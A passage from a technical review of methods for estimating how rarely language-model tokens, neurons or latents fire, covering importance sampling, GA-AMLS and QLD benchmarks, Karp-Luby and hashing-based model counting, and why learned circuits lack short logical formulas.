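L(p, q) = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much more an underestimate is penalized than an overestimate by the same factor. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, and α = 0 gives half the squared error. At α = 1.5, underestimates and overestimates by the same factor give the same loss. Parulekar and Liu multiply each token's loss by p^(α−2) before averaging, so that a tenfold error counts about as much at a probability of one in 100,000 as at one in a billion. At α = 1.5, an error by a factor m in either direction then gives a loss of about 2√m + 2/√m − 4, which is 3 for a tenfold error and 16 for a hundredfold one.

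The loss is a proper scoring rule, so honest estimates minimize its expected value. But the penalty for estimating zero depends heavily on ε. With the ε used at α = 1.5, an estimate of zero has a loss of about 30 when the true rate is one in a billion and about 3,400 when it is one in 100,000.

### GA-AMLS

Parulekar and Liu also introduce an extrapolation method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It applies splitting to activations instead of inputs, so it requires a distribution over activations, called the prior, rather than the probability of a token sequence. The default prior treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent, each following a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

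The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event is a score of at least zero. The sampler starts with 2,000 recorded activations. At each level it keeps the top 40% by score, refills the population with copies, and moves every activation by 900 Langevin steps of the form

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where π is the prior, h a step size and ξ random normal noise. The gradient term pulls u towards activations that are common under the prior. As in splitting on inputs, the sampler rejects any step that takes the score below the current level, and a Metropolis-Hastings test keeps the samples faithful to π. A rate of one in a billion takes about 23 levels, or some 40 million proposed steps.

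If the steps worked perfectly, the estimate would be unbiased for the event's probability under the prior. Running the sampler longer doesn't remove bias caused by a mismatch between the prior and the real activations. The sampler may also find activations that no input could produce.

Parulekar and Liu tested the effect of a wrong prior on 12 tokens from each of three distributions, using the two-layer model. On hexadecimal text, the share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low was 0% with three degrees of freedom, 8% with five, 50% with ten, and 92% with a normal prior. The prior had little effect on estimates for the other two distributions. A prior whose coordinates tend to be extreme together reduced the 8% to zero, but that is a difference of only one token. Checks found no sign that the Langevin steps were moving too slowly, which also suggests that the prior caused the worst errors.

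### A ranking that depends on the penalty

The main comparison used Wu and Hilton's models, distributions and range of probabilities, without the fitted curve. It also used a corrected version of the published QLD code, and the correction improved QLD's results. The table gives the average losses.

| Penalty | Layers | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (α = 1.5) | 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
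| | 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| | 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| Harsher on underestimates (α = 2) | 1 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one- and four-layer models and about tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did best on all three when underestimates were penalized more (α = 2), because it tends to overestimate the rates of rare tokens. Multiplying a less biased estimate by a fixed safety factor would give similar protection against underestimates, so this result is weak evidence that QLD estimates rates better.

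ITGIS and MHIS, which did best in the earlier experiment, came last at both settings, so their earlier lead depended on the fitted curve. Their new losses come largely from estimates of zero, though, and Parulekar and Liu show that these losses fall steeply as ε grows. In practice, users can at least recognize from a zero that ITGIS's search failed, while a bad estimate from QLD or GA-AMLS looks like any other.

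Even the best result in the table, a loss of 17, corresponds to an error of roughly a hundredfold. The typical error is smaller because a few very bad tokens dominate the averages, but errors still vary widely. Within each combination of model and distribution, the standard deviation of the error across tokens was 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten for GA-AMLS and 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. Repeated runs on the same token typically differed by no more than a tenth of a power of ten, so agreement between runs is almost no evidence of accuracy.

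The reference values are noisy too. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its reference rate has a standard error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer led consistently under equal penalties. Its advantage was in the rarer tokens. For tokens more common than about 5 in 10 million, QLD had the lower loss on the two- and four-layer models. Each GA-AMLS estimate also took 300 to 400 times as long as a QLD estimate.

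### From output tokens to internal components

Both experiments estimate how often a language model ranks a given token first, not how often a neuron, latent or circuit fires. These events have the same mathematical form, a condition on a recorded activation vector v. For an output token, the condition consists of 48,261 inequalities, one for each rival token. For a neuron or ordinary latent that takes v directly as input, it is the single inequality w·v + c > 0, where w holds the weights and c is the bias.

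That difference makes QLD in its published form no better than plain sampling. With one inequality, the shortest whitened vector that fires the component is perpendicular to the boundary, so the part along d alone determines whether the component fires. The estimate therefore equals the share of recordings that fired. A different split, such as one that gives each part half of the variance of w·v, would avoid this. The sorting trick still works for any split when there is only one inequality, but whether the two parts would be independent enough would need to be tested.

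Under GA-AMLS's default prior, w·v is a weighted sum of independent variables, so its tail can be calculated without splitting. If the weights are spread over many whitened coordinates, the heavy tails mostly average out and the sum is close to normal. The prior's width then matters more. The paper's pseudocode gives each coordinate a scale of 1, which for five degrees of freedom means a variance of 5/3, while the whitened recordings have a variance of 1. For a threshold 6 standard deviations above the mean, this difference alone would raise the estimate from about one in a billion to about 2 in a million.

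Other recent work on rare events in language models is even further from studying single components. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a whole completion as one random path, whose probability is the product of its token probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates the probability of events that may build up over an entire generated text. None of these papers tests extrapolation on an internal component's firing rate.

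The nearest evidence is Simon and colleagues' formula for dead latents, which assumes normally distributed signals and was most accurate where the tails were nearly normal. That test covered untrained latents and measured only how many were silent, so it doesn't show how well a fit would estimate any one latent's firing rate. A direct test is feasible, because a single large pass over a corpus would count every latent's firings and supply thousands of reference rates.

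## Counting the inputs that satisfy a logical formula

Sampling, splitting and extrapolation all involve running the network. A researcher who can write a component's firing condition as a logical formula doesn't need to run it, because the firing rate is the total probability of the inputs that satisfy the formula. If the inputs are n uniform random bits, each input has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the rate is the number of satisfying inputs divided by 2ⁿ. Finding that number is called model counting. When the bits have other probabilities, the task becomes weighted model counting. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) defines the weight of each satisfying input as the product of the probabilities of its bits.

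For some formulas, very rare firings become as cheap to measure as common ones. Whether this works depends on how the formula is built.

### DNF and CNF

A literal is a variable or its negation. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of literals, such as

(x₁ AND x₂ AND NOT x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₅).

A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of literals. Zhang and colleagues give the example (p OR NOT q) AND (q OR NOT p). Two of the four possible inputs satisfy it: both variables on, or both off.

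DNF suits a component that fires for any of several reasons, and CNF suits one that fires when an input meets all of several requirements. Both can express the 8-of-20 unit. The DNF version has one term for each set of 8 features, or 125,970 terms. The CNF version has one clause for each set of 13 features, or 77,520 clauses, and each clause requires at least one feature in its set to be on. The clauses all hold exactly when at most 12 features are off, which means at least 8 are on.

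### Why exact counting is hard

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, where a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for everything in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that exact counting is #P-complete for both DNF and CNF. In the handbook chapter *Approximate Model Counting*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi take this as a sign that an efficient exact algorithm is unlikely to exist.

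Finding one input that satisfies a DNF formula is easy, since it only requires making every literal true in a term that doesn't contradict itself. Counting all of them is hard because an input can satisfy many terms, so adding up the terms' probabilities counts that input more than once. The standard correction, inclusion-exclusion, uses the probability of every combination of terms, and the number of combinations grows from 7 for three terms to about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

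A fast exact counter for DNF formulas would also give a fast exact counter for CNF formulas, because negating a CNF formula gives a DNF formula of the same length, and the two counts add up to 2ⁿ. It could then be used to quickly determine whether a CNF formula has any satisfying input. This is the satisfiability problem (SAT), the standard example of a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

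Most uses of a firing rate don't need an exact figure. The usual goal is a fully polynomial randomised approximation scheme, or FPRAS. *On the Approximability of Weighted Model Integration on DNF Structures* (2020) defines this as an algorithm whose relative error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and whose running time is polynomial in the size of the formula, 1/ε and 1/δ. Plain sampling isn't an FPRAS because a single term of w literals has a rate of 2^(−w) on uniform bits, so the number of samples needed doubles with every added literal.

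### The Karp-Luby algorithm

Richard Karp and Michael Luby published an FPRAS for counting the inputs that satisfy a DNF formula in 1983. Suppose the formula has m terms, and let Pᵢ be the probability that an input drawn from the distribution D satisfies term i.

1. Compute every Pᵢ, and their sum S.
2. Pick a term at random, choosing term i with probability Pᵢ/S.
3. Draw an input from D, given that it satisfies the chosen term.
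4. Count the draw only if the input satisfies no earlier term on the list.
5. After N draws, estimate the rate as S times the fraction of draws that counted.

Step 4 corrects for overlap. Steps 2 and 3 together produce input x with term i with probability

(Pᵢ/S) × (D(x)/Pᵢ) = D(x)/S,

for every term i that x satisfies. An input that satisfies five terms can therefore turn up in five equally likely ways, and only one of the five counts. The probability r that a draw counts is the sum of D(x)/S over all satisfying inputs, each taken once, so r = p/S. Multiplying the counted fraction by S gives an unbiased estimate of p.

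The number of draws depends on how small r can get. S adds up D(x) once for every term that x satisfies, and no input satisfies more than m terms, so S ≤ mp. It follows that r = p/S ≥ 1/m. On average, at least one draw in m counts, however rare firing is. Chernoff's bound, applied to r instead of p, then shows that

N ≥ 3m ln(2/δ)/ε²

draws are enough, and p doesn't appear in the formula.

This is importance sampling with a mixture proposal that has one part for each term, like the mixture that worked for the unit with two groups of features. The formula's terms cover every way of firing, so the mixture does too. A variant replaces step 4 with a weight of 1/L, where L is the number of terms the input satisfies. This variant is the ordinary importance-sampling estimate, and its variance is never higher than that of the version with step 4.

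### Three terms of 20 literals

Suppose a component fires when uniform random bits satisfy at least one of three terms, each with 20 literals. The terms share 18 literals, and each has two more on variables that appear in no other term. Each term is satisfied with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so the sum of the three probabilities, S, is 2.86 in a million.

Draws that start from the first term always count. A draw that starts from the second counts unless the first term's two extra literals also happen to be true, so it counts with probability 3/4. A draw that starts from the third has to miss both other terms, which has probability 9/16. The algorithm picks each term equally often, so

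r = (1 + 3/4 + 9/16)/3 = 37/48, or 77%,

and the firing rate is S × 37/48, or 2.21 in a million. A direct count agrees: only 24 bits matter, and 37 of their 16,777,216 settings fire the component.

For 10% relative error at 95% confidence, the formula gives 3,320 draws for Karp-Luby. Plain sampling needs about 500 million by the same bound. If the terms shared 38 literals instead of 18, plain sampling would need about 5 × 10¹⁴, while Karp-Luby would still need 3,320. This example needs fewer draws than the formula gives, since the standard error with 3,320 draws is about 1%.

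The guarantee can be much looser than this. In the 8-of-20 unit, each term has probability 0.1⁸, so S = 0.00126 and r = 0.0004156/0.00126 = 0.33. About one draw in three counts, although the guaranteed minimum is only one in 125,970. A sampler that used this minimum to set its number of draws would take 139 million, about 50 times as many as plain sampling. The stopping rule of Dagum and his coauthors ends the run after 1,167 counted draws, which takes about 3,500 draws in all.

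### Running times

Step 4 may compare each draw with nearly every term, so in the worst case the number of comparisons grows with m². In 1989 Karp, Luby and Neal Madras reduced this to roughly m. Their version tries randomly chosen terms until it finds one that the input satisfies. If the input satisfies L of the m terms, this takes m/L tries on average, so the number of tries divided by m is an unbiased estimate of the weight 1/L. When inputs satisfy few terms, each input takes many tries, but r is large, so fewer draws are enough.

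The algorithm in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026) goes through the terms in one fixed order, which suits computer memory better than random jumps. For each draw, it chooses a random whole number R, which equals k with probability 1/(k(k + 1)), and abandons the draw once the input has satisfied more than R terms. A draw whose input satisfies L terms therefore survives with probability Pr(R ≥ L) = 1/L, so the share of draws that survive estimates r. The algorithm stops after a fixed number of draws have survived.

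The table gives their running times for 5% relative error at 95% confidence, on formulas with as many terms as variables. The middle column is for their improved version of the 1989 method, one that draws a variable's value only when a term requires it.

| Variables and terms | Karp, Luby and Madras | Improved 1989 method | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
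| 100,000 | 5.5 hours | 2 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 1 million | over a day | 36 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 100 million | over a day | over a day | 6.4 hours |

These results are good for long formulas, but they provide little evidence about rare firings, where the case for the method rests on the proof. Burkhardt and colleagues point out that nearly every input satisfies the formula on large instances of the older benchmarks, so plain sampling would work there. The formulas they generate for their own scaling tests have a milder version of the same weakness. Every term contains one of two stems, each one or two literals long, and almost any input that matches a stem also satisfies some term. This implies that roughly 40 to 75% of inputs satisfy the formula.

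### Why CNF is different

Karp (1991), in *An introduction to randomized algorithms*, calls it critical that the formula be in DNF. An estimate with a relative error below 100% is zero exactly when p is zero, so an FPRAS for CNF would solve SAT with high probability in polynomial time. The handbook chapter by Chakraborty and colleagues states the consequence as NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has ruled this out, but few theorists expect it.

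Negating a CNF formula doesn't help estimate a small firing rate p. The inputs on which the component doesn't fire satisfy a DNF formula, so Karp-Luby can estimate their share, 1 − p, to within 1%. But if p is one in a million, an error of that size is 10,000 times p. Negation does help when the component almost always fires, because the rare inputs are then the ones on which it doesn't.

The obstacle concerns relative error. For an additive error of 0.01, Hoeffding's 18,400 random inputs are enough for any formula.

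### Counting with a SAT solver

A SAT solver is a program that finds an input satisfying a CNF formula or proves that none exists. Its worst-case running time is exponential, but solvers often succeed on large formulas from practical applications. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi used a SAT solver to build ApproxMC, which they describe in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) as the first scalable counter for CNF formulas with a guarantee on relative error.

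ApproxMC thins out the satisfying inputs with random parity constraints, also called XOR constraints. Each constraint selects about half the variables at random and requires the number of selected variables that are on to be even, or to be odd, with a coin flip deciding which. Any given input passes with probability 1/2, independently of whether any one other input passes. The algorithm works as follows:

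1. Ask the solver for satisfying inputs, up to a fixed limit. If it runs out before the limit, the count is exact.
2. Otherwise, add random parity constraints until the solver finds at least one input but fewer than the limit.
3. Multiply the number found by 2ⁱ, where i is the number of constraints.
4. Repeat with fresh constraints and report the median.

To see why this works, suppose F inputs satisfy the formula. After adding i constraints, an average of F/2ⁱ remain. Any two inputs pass the constraints independently, so the variance of the number remaining is the sum of the inputs' individual variances, which is less than F/2ⁱ. An average of 100 remaining inputs therefore gives a relative standard error below 10%, whatever F is. If the part fires more rarely, fewer constraints are needed. Taking the median of several estimates then raises the chance of a good estimate from fair to high.

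The limit depends on the accuracy wanted. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) gives it as 9.84(1 + ε/(1 + ε))(1 + 1/ε)² for an estimate within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. That is about 72 inputs for a factor of 1.8 and 1,300 for a factor of 1.1. On uniform bits, 910,596 inputs fire the 8-of-20 unit. Thirteen constraints leave about 111 of them, which is over the limit of 72, and fourteen leave about 56. If the solver finds 53, the estimate is 53 × 2¹⁴ = 868,352, which is 4.6% too low.

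The solver takes up nearly all of a hashing-based counter's running time. In early counters of this kind, the number of solver calls grew in proportion to the number of variables. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) presents a version in which it grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. The 2013 tool handled formulas with tens of thousands of variables. By 2019, according to the handbook chapter, the best counters could handle some formulas with half a million variables in under two hours, with at least 99% confidence that the estimate was within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

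Those figures don't apply to every formula of that size, because a single solver call can still take exponential time. Long parity constraints also slow solvers down. Applying the constraints only to a set of variables that determines all the others can make them 10 to 100 times shorter without losing the guarantee. In a formula that encodes a whole network, with extra variables for its internal values, the input bits are such a set.

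ApproxMC counts every satisfying input equally, so it gives the firing rate on uniform bits. Weighted versions exist, but according to the handbook chapter they have been hard to scale. If the input features are independent, each can instead be replaced with a small formula over fair bits. For example, a feature that is on with probability 1/8 can be replaced with a formula that is true only when three fair bits are all on.

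Hashing also gives an FPRAS for DNF, because finding inputs that satisfy a DNF formula with parity constraints takes polynomial time. In the comparisons the chapter describes, no algorithm was best on every kind of DNF formula, and one of the algorithms with the worst theoretical running times solved the most benchmarks.

### What Karp-Luby needs

The Karp-Luby guarantee depends on three things:

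- a short list of terms that covers every way of firing;
- the probability of each term under the input distribution;
- a way to draw inputs from that distribution, given that a term is true.

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points out that the method also works beyond DNF. It can estimate the size of the union of any reasonably short list of sets, as long as one can compute the size of each set, sample from it and test whether an item belongs to it.

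Even a simple condition can have too many terms to list. *Reliability Connection*, a set of slides on networks with unreliable links, writes network failure as a DNF formula in which the network fails if all the links across some cut fail. Each term is easy to handle, but the number of cuts grows exponentially with the size of the network. Learned circuits also rarely have a short list of terms, though for different reasons.

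Independent bits meet the other two requirements, computing a term's probability and sampling an input that satisfies it. If each feature is on with probability 0.1, the term "features 3 and 7 are on and feature 12 is off" has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. To draw an input given the term, the sampler sets those three features and draws the rest as usual. The same approach works for Wu and Hilton's artificial text, where every token is independent and a literal becomes a condition on the token at one position. If each token instead depends only on the one before it, both steps take more computation but remain feasible.

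For natural text, there is no formula for the probability that several features are on together. Suppose a term requires three features that are each on for 1% of tokens. If they were independent, the term would hold on one token in a million. If they always appeared together, it would hold on one in a hundred. Real features can fall anywhere in between, or even exclude one another. A sampler also can't switch on the three features and fill in the rest of the text at random, because the rest has to be consistent with them.

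Using a language model as the input distribution doesn't fix this. The model gives the probability of any complete text, but the probability that the 50th token is "river" is a sum over every possible choice of the first 49. Generating 49 tokens and then forcing "river" produces texts in the wrong proportions, with too few openings that make "river" a likely next token.

One could instead estimate each term's probability by counting the texts in a corpus that match it, and use those texts as the conditional sample, but this works only when the corpus is already large enough to estimate the firing rate by counting firings directly. Every text that matches a term also fires the component, so a corpus with enough matches for even the most common term contains at least as many firings.

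## Why learned circuits lack short logical formulas

The Karp-Luby algorithm needs a short list of terms that covers every way a component can fire. Even a single neuron may have no such list. The shortest DNF formula for the 8-of-20 unit has 125,970 terms. Its firing rate still took only a short binomial sum to calculate, so a component's firing rate can be easy to calculate even when the component has no short formula.

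### Halfspaces and polytopes

A first-layer ReLU neuron fires on a halfspace, the set of inputs whose weighted sum plus bias is positive. A second-layer neuron takes the first layer's outputs as input. While the same first-layer neurons are on, each of those outputs is either zero or a linear function of the network's input, so the second-layer neuron's value before its own ReLU is linear too. Serra and Ramalingam (2020), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, call the set of active units an activation pattern. Each first-layer neuron contributes one inequality to a pattern, so the inputs that share a pattern form an intersection of halfspaces, or polytope. Within each polytope, the second-layer neuron fires on the part that satisfies one further inequality, and its whole firing set is the union of these parts.

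A layer of 100 neurons has 2^100 (about 10³⁰) conceivable on/off patterns. If the neurons read 20 real-valued inputs, geometry allows at most C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 20) of them, which is still about 7 × 10²⁰. Later layers can subdivide the polytopes that these patterns define. Trained networks often have fewer polytopes than the maximum, because some neurons are always on or always off over the inputs of interest, but Serra and Ramalingam still consider listing them one by one prohibitive. They instead estimate a lower bound on the number, using random parity constraints much as ApproxMC does.

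### How many terms a threshold needs

On binary features, a DNF formula for "at least k of n features are on" needs at least C(n, k) terms. For any input x with exactly k features on, some term T of the formula must be true. If T didn't mention one of those k features, it would stay true when that feature was turned off, and the formula would be wrongly true with only k − 1 features on. T must therefore require all k features to be on, which makes it false on every other input with exactly k features on. So each of the C(n, k) inputs with exactly k features on needs its own term.

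For the 8-of-20 unit, this gives the 125,970 terms. A unit that fires when at least 80 of 200 features are on needs about 10⁵⁷ terms. CNF formulas are also long. The dual argument, applied to inputs one feature short of the threshold, shows that the 8-of-20 unit needs C(20, 7) = 77,520 clauses.

Blais and Tan (2013), in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, trace the classical result for k = n/2, the majority function, to Quine in 1954. They also trace to him the result that majority is the worst case among monotone functions, in which turning a feature on never stops the component from firing.

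Functions that aren't monotone can need even more terms. Parity, which is true when an odd number of features are on, needs 2^(n−1) terms, or 524,288 for 20 features. If a term left out a feature, flipping that feature would change the parity but not the term, so the term would be true on some input with an even number on. Each term must therefore include all n features, which means it covers only one input, and half of the 2ⁿ inputs have an odd number on. Blais and Tan credit Lupanov with this result and with the proof that no function of n bits needs more terms. A two-layer network can compute parity, although a single ReLU neuron can't.

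### Small weights and overlapping features

Some halfspaces have short formulas. If the weights of 20 features are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288, the weighted sum is the input read as a binary number. Comparing it with a threshold takes at most 20 terms, one for each position where the input could first exceed the threshold and one for an exact match. Formulas get long when many weights have similar sizes, so that no small group of features determines the outcome.

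According to the popular superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the directions of different features overlap. A neuron that detects one feature then also picks up small amounts of many others. Ordinary training does not discourage this.

Suppose a neuron weights its main feature by 1 and 500 other features by 0.05 each, and fires when the total reaches 0.5. The main feature alone is enough to make it fire, and so are any 10 of the others. A formula that lists these combinations needs one term for the main feature and C(500, 10), or about 2.5 × 10²⁰, terms for the others.

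How much those extra terms matter depends on the input distribution. If the features are independent and each is on for 0.1% of inputs, ten or more of the others are on for only about 1.6 in 10 billion inputs, so the one-term rule "the main feature is on" gives almost exactly the right firing rate. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, the other features are enough to fire the neuron on 3.1% of inputs, about three times as often as the main feature is on. The one-term rule then misses most of the firings, even though the neuron's weights and shortest formula are the same in both cases.

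### Long formulas that are easy to count

The 8-of-20 unit is easy to count because only the number of active features matters, not which ones they are. Let T(i, j) be the probability that exactly j of the first i features are on, and let qᵢ be the probability of feature i. Then

T(i, j) = (1 − qᵢ) × T(i − 1, j) + qᵢ × T(i − 1, j − 1).

This is dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from a table of answers to smaller ones. The table has nine entries per feature, for counts of 0 to 7 and "8 or more", so computing the exact rate of 0.0004156 takes 180 updates. The features must be independent but can have different probabilities. The same method takes 16,200 updates for the 80-of-200 unit, which has 10⁵⁷ terms. Parity needs only two entries per feature, for odd and even. With 20 features at probability 0.1, its rate is (1 − 0.8²⁰)/2, or 49.4%.

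Unequal weights make the table larger because it needs an entry for every possible weighted sum, and 200 arbitrary weights can produce 2^200 different sums. The problem is a form of knapsack counting. *A Faster FPTAS for #Knapsack* (Gawrychowski, Markin and Weimann, 2018) defines this as counting how many subsets of a list of weights have a total of at most a given capacity.

A halfspace takes this form when written in terms of the features that are off. Any feature with a negative weight can be replaced with its negation, so that all the weights are positive. The neuron then fires when the weights of the off features total no more than a certain amount. The 8-of-20 unit, for example, fires when at most 12 features are off. The algorithm counts the inputs on which the neuron fires, not those on which it is silent, so a small relative error in the count is also a small relative error in the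 firing rate.

Exact knapsack counting is #P-complete, but Stefankovic, Vempala and Vigoda (2010), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions*, showed how to approximate the count to within a relative error of ε in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, without random sampling. Their algorithm rounds the counts but keeps the sums exact. Its table stores the smallest capacity at which the count reaches each of a series of levels, rather than a count for every capacity. Each level is a fixed small percentage above the last. For 200 features and 10% error, steps of about 0.05% are small enough, and about 280,000 levels cover all counts up to 2^200. The same rounding works on probabilities, so the features don't have to be fair coin flips.

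Ignoring logarithmic factors, the first algorithm took time n³/ε. Gawrychowski and colleagues reduced this to n^2.5/ε^1.5, and *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack* (2026) reduced it to n^2.4/ε^1.4. So we can efficiently estimate how often a single first-layer neuron with independent binary inputs fires, even if it rarely fires and however long its DNF formula is.

The Karp-Luby algorithm can also handle an OR of several halfspaces, using halfspaces in place of terms. The tables give the probability of each halfspace, and tracing back through a halfspace's table samples inputs from inside it. A rule such as "at least 8 of these 20 features, or at least 5 of those 30" therefore needs two halfspaces instead of hundreds of thousands of terms.

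### Where intersections and depth end this

An AND of halfspaces is much harder. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* (2010) gives a relative-error algorithm for counting the inputs that satisfy k knapsack constraints at once, but its running time grows as (n/ε) to a power of order k². This is polynomial for any fixed k, but for a polytope bounded by 100 neurons, the exponent is around 10,000.

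A second layer of neurons rules out a general algorithm altogether, unless NP = RP, because two layers can express any CNF formula. For each clause, let one first-layer neuron compute

ReLU(1 − the number of true literals in the clause),

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let a second-layer neuron read all of these with weight −1 and add a bias of 0.5. It fires exactly when every clause holds. An algorithm that estimated the firing rate of every second-layer neuron to within a fixed relative error would therefore also determine whether any CNF formula has a satisfying input. Trained neurons may well be easier than these constructed ones, but a method that works on them must rely on something about trained weights that this construction lacks.

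Relative-error estimation is hard even for a single layer if features can be multiplied together. A polynomial threshold function of degree d fires when a polynomial of degree d in the features is positive, and a halfspace is the case d = 1. Given a network of links between features, a degree-2 polynomial can count the links that join a feature that is on to one that is off, by summing xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ over all links. Deciding whether any input makes this count reach a given number is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-complete. A relative-error estimate would solve this problem, as it would SAT. Random sampling still gives an estimate with additive error.

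Quadratic conditions are common in language models. For example, an attention score, which determines how much one token draws on another, is a sum of products, each multiplying a feature at the first token by a feature at the second.

### Rules that are almost right

An exact formula may not be necessary. If a short rule agrees with the component on nearly every input, perhaps one can count the inputs that satisfy the rule instead.

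Let g(x) be 1 when the component fires and h(x) be 1 when the surrogate rule does. The difference g(x) − h(x) is 0 where they agree and 1 or −1 where they don't, so

|Pr[g = 1] − Pr[h = 1]| = |E[g − h]| ≤ E|g − h| = Pr[g ≠ h].

The two firing rates can therefore differ by at most the rate of disagreement. They differ by exactly that much when the mistakes are all false positives or all false negatives.

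The fraction of inputs on which a rule and a component disagree limits only the absolute difference between their firing rates, so this bound is of little use for rare components. If a rule agrees with a component on 99.9% of inputs and fires on 1 in 100,000, the component's true rate can be anywhere from zero to 101 in 100,000. A rule that never fires would agree even more often, on 99.999% of inputs, with a component that fires on 1 in 100,000. To guarantee a relative error of at most 10% at that rate, a rule would have to agree on 99.9999% of inputs.

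Theoretical results on approximation by DNF use the same additive measure. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007) proved in *Approximation by DNF* that a DNF of size 2^O(√n) can match the majority function on all but a fixed fraction ε of inputs, whereas the exact formula needs roughly 2ⁿ/√n terms. But the result concerns uniform random bits, on which majority fires about half the time, so an additive error of 1% is a relative error of only about 2%. Blais and Tan's proof that every function has a somewhat shorter approximate DNF begins by setting aside rare events, meaning functions that are true on less than a fraction ε of inputs, because the constant 0 already approximates them.

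Allowing some error doesn't always make formulas short, either. For parity on n features, Blais and Tan found that 2^((1−2ε)n) terms are enough for error ε, and that the exponent can hardly be improved. With 20 features and 10% error, this means 65,536 terms instead of the 524,288 in an exact formula. O'Donnell and Wimmer also constructed a monotone function for which any 99%-accurate DNF or CNF has size at least 2^Ω(n/log n).

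An approximate rule h can still help if sampling corrects its error. The true firing rate p of the component g is Pr[h = 1] + E[g − h], so one can compute the first term exactly by counting and estimate only the second from N random inputs. The variance of that estimate is at most Pr[g ≠ h]/N, compared with about p/N for plain sampling, so the rule saves work only when it is wrong less often than the component fires. If the component fires on 1 in 100,000 inputs and the rule is wrong on 1 in a million, this method needs about a tenth as many inputs as plain sampling. If the rule agrees with the component on only 99.9% of inputs, it can need 100 times as many.

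### Sufficient and necessary conditions

A rule that makes only one kind of mistake gives a bound on p, even if we haven't measured how often the rule and the component agree. If the component fires whenever the rule is true, the rate at which the rule is true is a lower bound on p. If the rule is true whenever the component fires, that rate is an upper bound.

Short DNF rules of this kind give poor lower bounds for the 8-of-20 unit. By the earlier argument, every term of a sufficient rule must require at least 8 features to be on, so each term holds with probability at most 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. A rule with 420 terms therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0.042 in 10,000, about 1% of the true rate. A lower bound of half the true rate requires at least 20,780 terms.

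If 8 features are on, then at least 4 of the first ten or at least 4 of the last ten must be on, so the rate at which this second condition holds is an upper bound. The condition also has 420 terms, and it holds on 254 inputs in 10,000, which is 61 times the true rate.

*On DNF approximators for monotone Boolean functions* (Blais, Håstad and colleagues, 2013) shows that allowing only one kind of mistake generally requires many more terms. A sufficient condition that matches majority on 90% of uniform inputs needs 2^(n−O(√n log n)) terms. O'Donnell and Wimmer's approximation avoids most of those extra terms by making mistakes in both directions, so its rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on majority's rate.

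One-sided rules work better when a few reasons for firing account for most of the probability. In the overlapping-features example, when each feature is on 0.1% of the time, the one-term sufficient condition gives a lower bound almost equal to the firing rate. The remaining difficulty is proving from the weights that a rule is one-sided. Sampling can't establish this, because a rule with no exceptions in a million random inputs could still have exceptions on about 3 inputs in a million.

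### Rules extracted from attention heads

An attention head compares the current token with each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and looked for logical rules that predict when the autoencoders' latents fire.

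Friedman and colleagues build their rules from skip-grams, which are pairs of features that must appear in order but not necessarily side by side. For example, one latent fires on "then" when "If" appears earlier in the text. They describe each latent as an OR of skip-grams. To find a latent's skip-grams, they took the 100 input features that most raise its value, paired each with the 100 features of the current token that attend to it most strongly, and ranked the 10,000 pairs by their weights or by a gradient-based estimate of their importance.

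They report that about 100 skip-grams describe most latents well, though latents in later layers needed more skip-grams and the rules fit them less well. This is the best evidence here for short formulas. Since the earlier feature can be at any position in a 64-token sequence, 100 skip-grams become at most 6,400 DNF terms, which the Karp-Luby algorithm can easily handle. But the algorithm also needs the probability of each term, which natural text doesn't provide.

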